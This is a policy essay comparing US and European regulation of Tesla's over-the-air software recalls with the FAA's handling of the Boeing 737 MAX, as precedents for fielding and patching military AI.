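# Tesla's over-the-air recalls and the Boeing 737 MAX fix as precedents for patching military AI

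## Approval before use and correction after use

Two US regulators have had to decide whether a software patch can make up for inadequate testing before release when automation already in public use proves unsafe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) faced this question over Tesla's driver-assistance software, which Tesla set out to correct in December 2023 with new code for about two million cars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced it over the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, and the model was then grounded for 20 months while Boeing replaced its flight-control software. Armed forces face the same question when they plan to field AI systems early and improve them in use.

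Pre-deployment assurance is the testing, analysis and review that a system passes before anyone relies on it. US law lets carmakers do this work alone but requires aircraft manufacturers to do it under a regulator's supervision. The two industries also follow different legal procedures to correct their mistakes.

### Cars: self-certification and recall

No US official approves a car model before it goes on sale. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA writes safety standards and manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet them, a system called self-certification. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency does not certify vehicles and that the law requires manufacturers to use "reasonable care" in certifying theirs. NHTSA has run compliance tests since 1968, but a car does not have to pass them before a dealer can sell it.

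The Act also requires NHTSA to state each standard in objective terms. That works well for a brake hose or a headlamp, which a laboratory can measure. It is harder to write an objective standard for whether a driver will keep watching the road after the car has been steering for an hour. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the filing for the Autopilot recall, the fields for a violated standard contain only the code for "not reported".

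Tesla could still have to recall the cars, because a recall does not require a breached standard. NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, a guide for owners, gives two grounds for a recall, which are that the vehicle falls short of a minimum standard or that it creates an unreasonable safety risk. A carmaker can therefore certify a car correctly and still have to recall it later. Either the manufacturer or NHTSA can decide that a recall is needed. The law then requires the manufacturer to file a public report, write to owners within 60 days of telling NHTSA, and provide a free fix, known as the remedy.

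For most of the history of recalls, mechanics fixed defects by fitting a part, and NHTSA's guide still refers owners to a dealership. In an over-the-air update, the manufacturer sends new software to the vehicle wirelessly, so the owner does not need a mechanic or an appointment.

NHTSA can open a defect investigation without waiting for the manufacturer to admit a problem. The first stage is a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA can upgrade to an engineering analysis if the evidence warrants a closer look. If it doubts after a recall that the remedy was adequate, it can investigate the remedy through a recall query.

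### Airliners: type certification and airworthiness directives

An airliner may not carry passengers until the government has approved its design, a process called type certification. FAA staff review the design and how the manufacturer proposes to show that it meets the rules. Ground and flight tests follow, along with an evaluation of the aircraft's maintenance needs and suitability for service. According to the agency, certification takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a revision of an existing one. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, a revision of the 737 Next Generation, in January 2012, and the FAA finished certifying it in March 2017.

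Under the rules in the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, a major change to an approved design needs its own approval. Boeing therefore needed FAA approval for its new flight-control software, as it had for the original, and could not send the software to airlines the way Tesla sends updates to drivers.

The contrast with cars is weaker in practice than on paper. The FAA delegates part of the certification work to qualified people inside the manufacturers through Organization Designation Authorization. The agency maintains that it "has never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". But the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) reports that investigators for a House of Representatives committee concluded that the FAA had delegated significant parts of the MAX's certification to Boeing and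 then supervised too little of the aircraft's development. Even so, FAA pilots and engineers tested the aircraft's flight controls in the air before the agency approved it, whereas Tesla could sell Autopilot without any NHTSA official having to try it first.

Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA corrects unsafe conditions through binding orders called airworthiness directives. Under the federal rule, published online as eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the agency issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and expects the same condition in others of that design. A directive can require inspections or repairs. It can also limit how crews operate the aircraft, which lets the FAA act before a repair exists. The agency typically publishes a proposed rule before a final one, as it explains in FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, but it can move much faster in an emergency.

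Recalls and airworthiness directives also put the main duty on different parties. A recall obliges the manufacturer to offer a remedy, but NHTSA can only urge the car's owner to accept it. An airworthiness directive binds whoever operates the aircraft, and an airline that has not complied breaks the law each time it flies that aircraft.

### The systems at issue

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the car gives warnings or intervenes briefly, for instance by braking in an emergency. A Level 1 system helps continuously with either speed or steering, and a Level 2 system helps with both. At Levels 0 to 2, the driver is fully responsible and must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but the driver must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no driver within a limited area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.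 According to NHTSA, consumers cannot buy a Level 4 or Level 5 car.

Tesla sells two driver-assistance products, Autopilot and a supervised version of Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both are Level 2, though their names suggest more. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which matches the speed of the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla designed Autopilot's Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, while FSD also handles city streets. Every new Tesla came with basic Autopilot for nearly seven years, until the company removed Autosteer from the standard equipment in January 2026. A buyer who wants the car to steer itself must now pay $99 a month for FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Existing owners keep the features they bought, according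 to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*, so the software that Tesla recalled in 2023 is still in use.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a much narrower piece of automation. The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and can pitch its nose up in some circumstances, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. Its main input comes from an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle grows too steep, MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot must then pull harder on the control column to raise the nose further, and federal rules require this increasing resistance. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which made the redesign compulsory, notes that an aircraft in normal flight should never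 reach an angle at which MCAS switches on. In the original design, however, one faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

A Tesla driver chooses to turn on Autopilot and knows that it is on. MCAS acted without the pilot requesting it, and the Congressional Research Service noted that Boeing had not advised airlines to train their crews on how it worked, or even that it existed.

### The two cases in outline

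NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot on August 13, 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on June 8, 2022. In October 2023 the agency began meeting with Tesla about its tentative conclusions, and on December 5 Tesla agreed to a recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The company filed its report a week later. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, some built as early as October 2012, and Tesla described the defect as controls that might not be sufficient to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer. The remedy was an over-the-air update with stronger alerts and more checks on the driver, which Tesla planned to start sending the day it filed the report.

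Drivers could keep using Autopilot throughout the 28 months between the opening of the investigation and the recall. Tesla then distributed the update quickly and widely. January 2026 figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) show that Tesla had installed it on 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent of the total. But wide installation did not mean that the update had made the cars safer. NHTSA opened a recall query on April 25, 2024, and its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the results of the agency's preliminary tests on updated cars as the reasons.

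The 737 MAX case began on October 29, 2018, when Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta. The FAA made its first risk assessment on November 5 and issued an emergency airworthiness directive on November 7 (FAA, 2020). The directive required crews to use a revised procedure if the stabilizer ran away under certain conditions, but it did not change the software. The aircraft kept flying under this interim measure (a restriction, warning or grounding that applies until the permanent fix is ready). On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. According to the FAA, the two accidents killed 346 people.

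The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes the next 20 months of work, including failure tests, software audits and a certification flight test. The agency lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, but before resuming flights, airlines had to install the new software, change some of the wiring, test the sensors and retrain their pilots.

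### Replacing assurance or repairing what it missed

A patch can replace assurance that the maker skipped, or correct a fault that survived assurance. In the first case, the maker releases a system while some question about its safety is still open, watches what happens, and changes the software if the answer turns out badly. The code might be the same in both cases, but the evidence behind it is very different. After a change to a well-tested system, engineers can repeat the earlier tests to see whether the change broke something that used to work (regression testing). They can also work out why those tests missed the fault and add one that would have caught it. If nobody tested the relevant behavior, engineers have no earlier tests of it to repeat, so they must either do the missing work late or learn from users whether the fix succeeded, as they learned of the fault.

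The MAX is mostly a case of a fault that survived assurance. Certification took five years and included test flights with MCAS, but the dangerous behavior still got through. The assurance was also partly missing, because House investigators described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing that contributed to withholding critical details from the FAA. To the extent that the FAA lacked those details, it could not review the aircraft that entered service.

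Autopilot is harder to classify. Tesla tested its own product, as US law allows, and didn't have to show the results to any outside body before selling it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found that the design had not been sufficient to keep drivers engaged, and called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely. Other carmakers had made more cautious choices, so a manufacturer could have examined before release whether the design would keep drivers engaged. Tesla may have done so and reached a different judgment. But the independent examination came years after the first sales and drew heavily on a review of 956 reported crashes. On this evidence, the 2023 update did at least part of what assurance before sale is meant to do.

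Adequate assurance for Autopilot and the 737 MAX would have had to include tests with ordinary users, some of them distracted or surprised. Tesla relied on drivers to notice what Autopilot could not handle. Boeing relied on pilots to recognize and stop an unwanted stabilizer movement, but the FAA concluded from the flight recorders that the crews in both crashes had been unable to manage that movement along with the failed sensor's other cockpit effects.

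An armed force faces the same choice when it considers fielding a system before testing is finished. It may have good reasons to do so, since a drone may arrive too late to protect anyone, opponents change their tactics faster than testers can keep up, and some faults will appear only in use because no test range reproduces a battlefield. The prospect of a quick patch makes early fielding easier to defend. But a commander who promises to patch a system later might mean that engineers will repair whatever the tests missed, or that soldiers will discover in combat what nobody tested, and these are very different promises to the people who have to work beside it. The ministry that wants the system usually also approves and operates it, even where its testers report separately from its buyers. It can formally go ahead despite a problem through risk acceptance, in which a named official decides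 to operate a system with a known hazard, but the official can weigh only hazards that somebody has already found. Grounding may also be far more harmful than it was in civil aviation, because airlines could fly other aircraft while Boeing worked on the MAX, while a unit in contact with an enemy may have no substitute for the system.

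## When an over-the-air update counts as a recall

A carmaker that discovers a fault in its software can often send out corrected code within days. If the fault is a safety defect, the company must also recall the cars. But the company is usually the first to judge whether a fault is a safety defect. If it decides the update is merely an improvement, people outside the company may never learn what the update was for.

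### From defect to remedy

The Safety Act's definition of a defect is broad enough to include code because it covers a vehicle's performance as well as its construction, components and materials. A defect relates to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. Drivers' mistakes do not necessarily excuse the manufacturer. In a 1975 case about broken General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court ruled that a vehicle is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including misuse the manufacturer could reasonably expect. NHTSA applied this reasoning to automation in a 2016 enforcement bulletin, warning that a system may be defective if it does not adequately account for a distracted driver who fails to take back control. Tesla eventually reported a similar defect in Autopilot.

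Most recalls start with the manufacturer, which must notify NHTSA once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect relates to safety. Because a company could put off that decision indefinitely, the regulations set a deadline that can pass before the company has decided. The report is due within five working days after the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, as NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla in a letter.

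The government can also act first. Section 30118 of the Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30118*, requires the Secretary of Transportation to notify the manufacturer immediately after making an initial decision that a vehicle contains a safety defect. NHTSA exercises the Secretary's powers. It must give the manufacturer the information behind the decision and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It can make a final decision only after the manufacturer and other interested people have had a chance to respond, according to PolicyRisk's *§30118 Notification of defects and noncompliance*. NHTSA can then order a recall, but it seldom does because manufacturers usually agree to one beforehand, as Tesla did over Autopilot while disputing the agency's analysis.

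OpenJurist's *49 USC 30119* requires the letter to owners to describe the defect clearly, evaluate the risk, explain how to get the remedy and give the earliest date for it. The manufacturer can repair the car, replace it with the same or a similar one, or refund the price minus an allowance for wear, according to PolicyRisk's *§30120 Remedies for defects and noncompliance*. A software update is plainly a repair. The manufacturer must then report its progress quarterly for eight quarters and annually for another three years, according to PolicyRisk. The figure of almost 99 percent for the Autopilot recall comes from one of these reports.

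### No approval before release

None of these steps requires NHTSA to test or approve a remedy before the manufacturer sends it out. Section 30120 requires the manufacturer to file its remedy program with the agency, which makes the program public, but not to wait for the agency's consent. NHTSA's guidance for owners likewise describes the agency as monitoring recalls, which it can do only after manufacturers have started making repairs.

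The agency's stronger powers also apply late in the process. If a manufacturer fails to repair a car adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or refund the price. NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has met its duty to provide a remedy, and can order specific action if it has not. The agency can gather evidence through a recall query, but by then the cars have been running the new software for some time.

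Congress wrote these rules for mechanical repairs. Dealers fitted replacement parts one car at a time over many months, so there was a fair chance of discovering a bad part before most owners received it. An over-the-air remedy can reach most of a fleet in days. The manufacturer can withdraw a bad update just as quickly, but only after noticing the problem. If a car brakes for no reason, drivers will report it within hours, but they are much less likely to report that an update has left them slightly too inattentive.

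### The emergency-light update of 2021

Soon after NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation, it had to say what separated an improvement from a recall. On August 31, 2021, the agency asked Tesla about the crashes with emergency vehicles that had prompted the investigation. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent some cars an update that let Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and change the car's speed.

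On October 12, 2021, Gregory Magno, the head of one of NHTSA's vehicle defects divisions, wrote to ask Tesla why it had not filed a recall notice. He wrote that a manufacturer that uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice on time. The Los Angeles Times quoted this rule the next day in *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

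NHTSA asked Tesla for a chronology of the investigations and studies behind the update, including the road incidents that motivated it. Tesla also had to explain which cars had received the update and why others could not receive it. For each crash under investigation, the company had to assess whether the new software would have changed the timing or the outcome. Magno also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal basis it declined.

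The question about the crashes was awkward for Tesla. If the update would have prevented some of them, the company would struggle to argue that the old software had posed no unreasonable risk, but if it would have prevented none, the update had done little about the problem NHTSA was investigating.

Tesla had a possible defense. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to see the fire engine, and software that helps the driver see it adds something Tesla never promised. A carmaker that fits better headlamps to next year's model isn't admitting that last year's were defective. And if every safety improvement counted as admitting a defect, manufacturers would have a reason to stop improving old cars. But the 1975 ruling weakens this defense, because a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will stop watching the road. Whether the old software was defective would then depend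 on how often drivers did so and how serious the consequences were, which is what Magno was trying to find out.

The letter also covered FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla was giving to ordinary owners. NHTSA asked how Tesla chose these drivers, how many had applied and which of the cars belonged to employees. It also demanded copies of any agreements with owners about access to the software. If Tesla did not answer by November 1, it could be fined up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a cap of about $115 million for a related series of violations. These fines were for withholding information, not for failing to recall the cars.

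NHTSA stated a general rule but never publicly applied it to the September update that prompted it. The agency did not order a recall over that update, and the Autopilot recall two years later concerned drivers' misuse, not the detection of emergency vehicles.

### The first driver-assistance recalls fixed over the air

Tesla filed its next driver-assistance recall 17 days after Magno's letter, and two more by February 2023. All three concerned cars with FSD Beta, but the faults were quite different.

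| Recall | Fault | Cars | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21V-846 | False collision warnings and sudden braking | 11,704 | Less than two days after the faulty release |
| 22V-037 | Rolling through all-way stops | 53,822 | About two weeks after the recall decision, and over 15 months after the feature's release |
| 23V-085 | Unlawful or unpredictable driving at intersections and when speed limits changed | 362,758 | More than three weeks after NHTSA asked for a recall |

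An over-the-air update caused the fault behind recall 21V-846. Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent a new release to its FSD Beta drivers, and by the next morning some were reporting false collision warnings and braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the problem to two computer chips that lost contact when the car woke from a standby mode. The car's video-processing neural networks then ran less consistently and could calculate a negative velocity for other vehicles, which made the car react as though it were about to hit something.

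Tesla canceled the release on cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, it turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault on demand and had written a fix, which they tested overnight and started sending out on Monday morning. Tesla decided on Tuesday to issue a recall and filed the report on Friday, by which time all but 17 of the cars had the new software. It planned to write to owners on December 28. A later listing, *Unexpected activation of automatic emergency brake*, gives a slightly higher total of 11,728 cars and a completion rate of 100 percent.

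This is close to the best case for patching. Customers noticed the fault at once, engineers could reproduce it at will, and after the correction they could show that the same sequence no longer triggered it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. But it did all this before NHTSA received the report, so the agency could not have had any part in approving the fix. The interim measure also left drivers without a working safety feature for some hours.

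Tesla deliberately designed FSD Beta to make the rolling stops in 22V-037, passing through some all-way stops without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) dates the feature's release to October 20, 2020. The company met with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided to issue a recall on January 20. NHTSA put the number of affected cars at 53,822. Tesla again knew of no crashes, and it planned to remove the feature with an update in early February, according to Consumer Reports.

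The patch was simple because Tesla only had to turn the feature off, and anyone could check it by watching whether a car stopped. It is harder to explain why the feature had been on public roads for 15 months. An outside reviewer could have objected to it from a description of what the software did, without crash data or a test drive. The recall substituted for a review that nobody outside Tesla had carried out before release.

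On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about how FSD Beta behaved in four road situations, again including stop signs, and asked for a recall. The two then met numerous times to discuss Tesla's proposed improvements, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*. Tesla filed the report on February 15, before releasing the update. The recall covered 362,758 cars, and Tesla mailed letters to owners on April 15, according to Justia's *TESLA MODEL X 2022*.

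The meetings gave NHTSA some say in the remedy before its release, which the Act does not guarantee. But it would have been difficult to decide what counted as a successful remedy. According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the new software responded to a yellow light by weighing how hard the car would have to brake against how long it would need to clear the intersection and how far it would get before the light turned red. Tesla expected this to make the car's behavior "more natural and human-like". The update also made the approach to stop signs "more perceptible and natural", and the car reacted earlier to speed-limit signs. When the car left a turn lane to go straight, it would signal as it did for a lane change.

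An inspector can check whether the turn signal flashes, but no single drive can confirm that behavior is "more natural", and the release notes give no threshold that the software had to meet. The engineers who fixed the false braking could reproduce the fault before the fix and check that it no longer occurred afterward. For a decision that depends on distance, speed and the timing of a light, they would need many trials and an agreed rate of acceptable errors. The update also still let drivers set a speed above the limit by a percentage, and it added a visual warning when the set speed exceeded the detected limit by more than 50 percent. European regulators later objected to the percentage setting.

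### The argument over the word "recall"

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to the FSD Beta recall by writing on Twitter that the word "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air software update. His complaint is understandable, because to most people a recall of 362,758 cars means 362,758 trips to a workshop, whereas Tesla's customers could install the remedy at home. The word covers both a wheel that may fall off and a car that reacts slowly to a speed-limit sign, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how dangerous a manufacturer's cars are.

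This argument has some merit as a point about language. The headings of sections 30118 to 30120 refer to notification and remedies and do not contain the word "recall". But that also means changing the word would not change Tesla's duties, which follow from the defect and apply whether a mechanic makes the repair or Tesla sends it wirelessly. Tesla itself called the FSD Beta fix an "Over-the-Air (OTA) recall" in its release notes.

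Exempting wireless updates from recall rules would weaken disclosure and oversight, as well as sparing Tesla an unflattering word. The hour-by-hour account of the false braking in October 2021 is public because Tesla had to file it. Without a recall, a manufacturer has no five-day deadline and no completion rate to report, and NHTSA has no recall remedy to investigate if crashes continue. Recalls also matter for liability. In *Important Safety Recall*, the letter about rolling stops, Tesla told owners it had decided "that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". An injured person's lawyer can use that sentence, even if it doesn't prove that the defect caused a particular crash.

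A better complaint would be that the system rewards manufacturers for staying silent about defects. A manufacturer that admits to a defect gets headlines and perhaps lawsuits, while one that describes the same code as an improvement may get neither. NHTSA has also accepted some later updates without a recall, which makes it harder to predict when one is required. This is a reason to enforce the "should have known" standard more consistently, but not a good reason to exempt software, because an exemption would let every manufacturer that can send updates benefit from staying silent.

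### European approval before the update

In Europe, a manufacturer must approach the regulator before it releases some software updates. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, applies in the European Union and many other countries but not in the United States. It requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it records, checks and delivers new code. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the code affects any system covered by the vehicle's type approval. A new version of the music player does not, so it needs no consent. If an update does affect such a system, the manufacturer must go back to the authority that granted the approval, which can accept the change as it stands or require further tests.

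For Tesla, this authority is RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator, which approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 after studying it for more than 18 months. Tesla must submit any significant update to RDW for checking in advance, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). It must also report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports. Electrek (2026) said these reports were due at least once a year, but RDW has since raised the minimum to once a month.

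RDW did much of the testing that US officials were not required to do. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with the system in Europe, comparing test vehicles that had FSD with the most recent Teslas that did not. This comparison controls for the age of the cars, but test drivers may supervise the system more carefully than customers do.

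By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the approved system on board had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands without what RDW considered a relevant incident. This is reassuring about frequent faults, but the distance is too short to show much about the risk of death. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometers, so 24 million kilometers of ordinary driving would involve only about 0.12 deaths on average.

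Critics questioned the evidence and RDW's independence. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) pointed to a June 15 Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW denied this and said it had checked Tesla's data and statistical analysis itself (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) described emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Prior approval gives a manufacturer a reason to lobby the regulator, much as Boeing's role in its own certification gave the FAA a reason to supervise more closely.

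The Dutch approval was not valid across the EU. Parts of the system go beyond existing rules, so Tesla needs an exemption and must demonstrate at least the level of safety those rules provide. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that other member states may recognize a national approval while a committee of all member states decides whether to authorize it for the whole bloc. Finland recognized the Dutch approval on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

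Several governments objected to the speed setting. The version that RDW approved in April let drivers choose a speed up to 50 percent above the limit, such as 120 kilometers per hour where the limit was 80. The Swedish Transport Administration warned that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the feature, GoAuto (2026) reported. Germany offered its support if Tesla renamed the product and capped the setting at 10 percent above the limit.

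Tesla gave way, and on November 3 RDW approved a cut in the margin from 50 to 10 percent, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). This lowers the top speed in the same example to 88. The margin also resets to zero whenever the car starts, and the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW found that the changes would have no adverse or unintended effects, left the existing approval unchanged, and informed nine other countries that had adopted it. Tesla could then send the update over the air.

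RDW's examination had not stopped the 50 percent margin in April. Other governments' objections mattered because Tesla needed their votes. Those governments did not have to prove that the setting was a defect or wait for crashes to accumulate. In the United States, NHTSA would have had to make the case that the setting posed an unreasonable risk, and the company could have contested it.

The committee has yet to decide and has postponed its discussion to December 15, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). In early December, the European Commission confirmed further safety conditions for approval, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, once among the most vocal skeptics, said on December 4 that it would vote in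 favor, after Tesla had also tightened its monitoring of drivers. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals already in force, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), so the system could lose its permission on roads where thousands of people already use it.

The European procedure is stricter than a US recall, but outsiders can see less of it. The safety group ETSC complained in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outside groups no formal opportunity to ask questions or comment. RDW says it cannot always disclose what it learns from manufacturers, because they submit commercially sensitive information. Dutch drivers therefore cannot check much of what RDW found in its 18 months of testing, whereas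 anyone can look up which two chips stopped communicating in Tesla's cars in October 2021.

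## The 2023 Autopilot recall and the evidence on its effect

Tesla's recall of Autopilot grew out of NHTSA's engineering analysis EA22002, for which the agency reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly happened while the system was in use. It gathered these reports up to August 30, 2023. According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024), the agency excluded 489 of the crashes because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. Investigators sorted the other 467 into three types.

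### What the investigators found

In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These include the collisions with emergency vehicles that started the investigation, and 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people. To judge whether an attentive driver could have done better, NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 crashes where it could. In 59 of them, the driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard and react. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 500 feet in that time. In 135 crashes with usable records, 82 percent of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

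In one of the fatal crashes, in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across the road. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

In another 145 crashes, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road while Autosteer was on, and usually left its lane almost at once. In the remaining 111, the driver turned the steering wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer. The cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

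Tesla's software checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing torque, the slight turning force of their hands on the wheel. Krisher (2023) reported in *Tesla's recall of 2 million cars relies on a fix* that in 43 crashes with detailed data, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the final second. Some may have grabbed the wheel only when they saw the hazard. But NHTSA also found that drivers had crashed while meeting all of Tesla's criteria for attention. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, told Krisher that hands on the wheel are "a poor measure of attention".

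None of this proves that Autopilot made the drivers inattentive, since people also look at their phones in cars that cannot steer themselves. NHTSA based its case partly on a comparison with other carmakers' designs. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and Autosteer switched off if they succeeded. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. If every correction turns the system off, a driver has a reason to stop making corrections. The agency concluded that Tesla's combination of weak checks and a permissive system had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role.

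### A recall without an agreed diagnosis

Tesla agreed to the recall to end the investigation, but did not accept the analysis behind it. In its recall report, which NHTSA published, the company estimated that every car covered had the defect but entered "not reported" for the cause. It had found nine warranty claims that might be related. Warranty claims are a poor guide to this kind of defect, because a driver can become inattentive without any part of the car breaking.

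Tesla publicly maintained that the driver is responsible. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a Tesla page for owners, answers "Yes" to the question of whether the car is safe to drive, then warns that misuse may increase the risk of a collision. The company also assured owners that neither the recall nor the remedy would disable Autosteer.

NHTSA nevertheless wrote that its own analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall report. The two agreed only that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse, not on why the cars had crashed. The report contains no estimate of how many crashes the new software should prevent. Engineers who repair a known fault can say in advance what should stop happening, but Tesla had promised only to "further encourage" drivers to do what they were already responsible for doing.

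### The five parts of the remedy

In May 2024 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions about the fix. The letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), divides the fix into five parts.

**Confusion about what is switched on.** This part of the recall addressed drivers who turned off Autosteer without realizing it. Tesla added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a control instead of two. With that option on, accidentally turning the wheel cancels the cruise control as well as the steering, and the car slows down enough for the driver to notice. But Tesla left the option off in cars already on the road, so their owners had to find it in a menu. They could also turn it off again at any time, and NHTSA found that a driver could do this even while the car was moving.

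After testing the update, Consumer Reports complained that with the option on, a driver who steers around a pothole also loses cruise control, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says*. Tesla intended this, but it gives people a reason to leave the option off.

**Use away from highways.** Drivers could turn on Autosteer away from the controlled-access highways it was meant for, and they still could after the update. The update made checks on driver attention stricter when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs off those highways. NHTSA mentioned no setting that turns these checks off. Cummings pointed out to Krisher that Tesla did not promise "geofencing" in its filing, which would prevent the software from working outside the roads it was designed for.

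Some drivers stopped watching the road as soon as Autopilot took over, so the update monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on. NHTSA again described no way for drivers to disable this check, but by May 2024 Tesla had changed both its sensitivity and the period over which it sampled the driver's behavior. NHTSA did not say whether the changes made the check stricter or more lenient, only that it would look into the reasons for them. A mechanic's repair usually stays unchanged, but a manufacturer can revise a wireless remedy in any later release, and the owner may never notice.

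Under the recall, drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings to pay attention would lose Autopilot for a week, with no way to opt out. The suspension followed three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. After a Model S collided with a tractor-trailer crossing a highway in May 2016, Tesla had introduced a milder "strike out" rule that took Autopilot away for the rest of the drive. NHTSA then closed its investigation of the 2016 crash without identifying a defect trend, though it reserved the right to act later. The Warrenton crash seven years after that collision also involved a Tesla on Autopilot and a truck crossing its path, so this history gives little reason to expect much from a longer penalty alone.

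Because drivers overlooked alerts, Tesla enlarged the text of the attention warning and moved it higher on the center screen, closer to the driver's line of sight, but only in the Model 3 and Model Y. Drivers had no reason to want to undo this change, and NHTSA mentioned no setting for doing so.

All five parts concern the driver. None improves the car's ability to recognize a parked fire engine, the problem that prompted the investigation. Laing (2023), in *Tesla Critics Say the Autopilot Recall Fixes Don't Go Far Enough*, reported this objection in the week of the recall, along with some praise from safety advocates. The recall also doesn't deal directly with slippery roads, which accounted for almost a third of the relevant crashes. Tesla wrote an update to reduce hydroplaning crashes but released it outside the recall.

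### Two million installations

Tesla distributed the remedy faster than workshops could have. Its first quarterly report, filed on May 1, 2024, listed 1,821,966 cars as fixed, or 90 percent. The share rose to 94 percent in the second report and, according to NHTSA, to almost 99 percent by the end of 2025. Cars with a cabin camera and recent hardware got the software before older ones.

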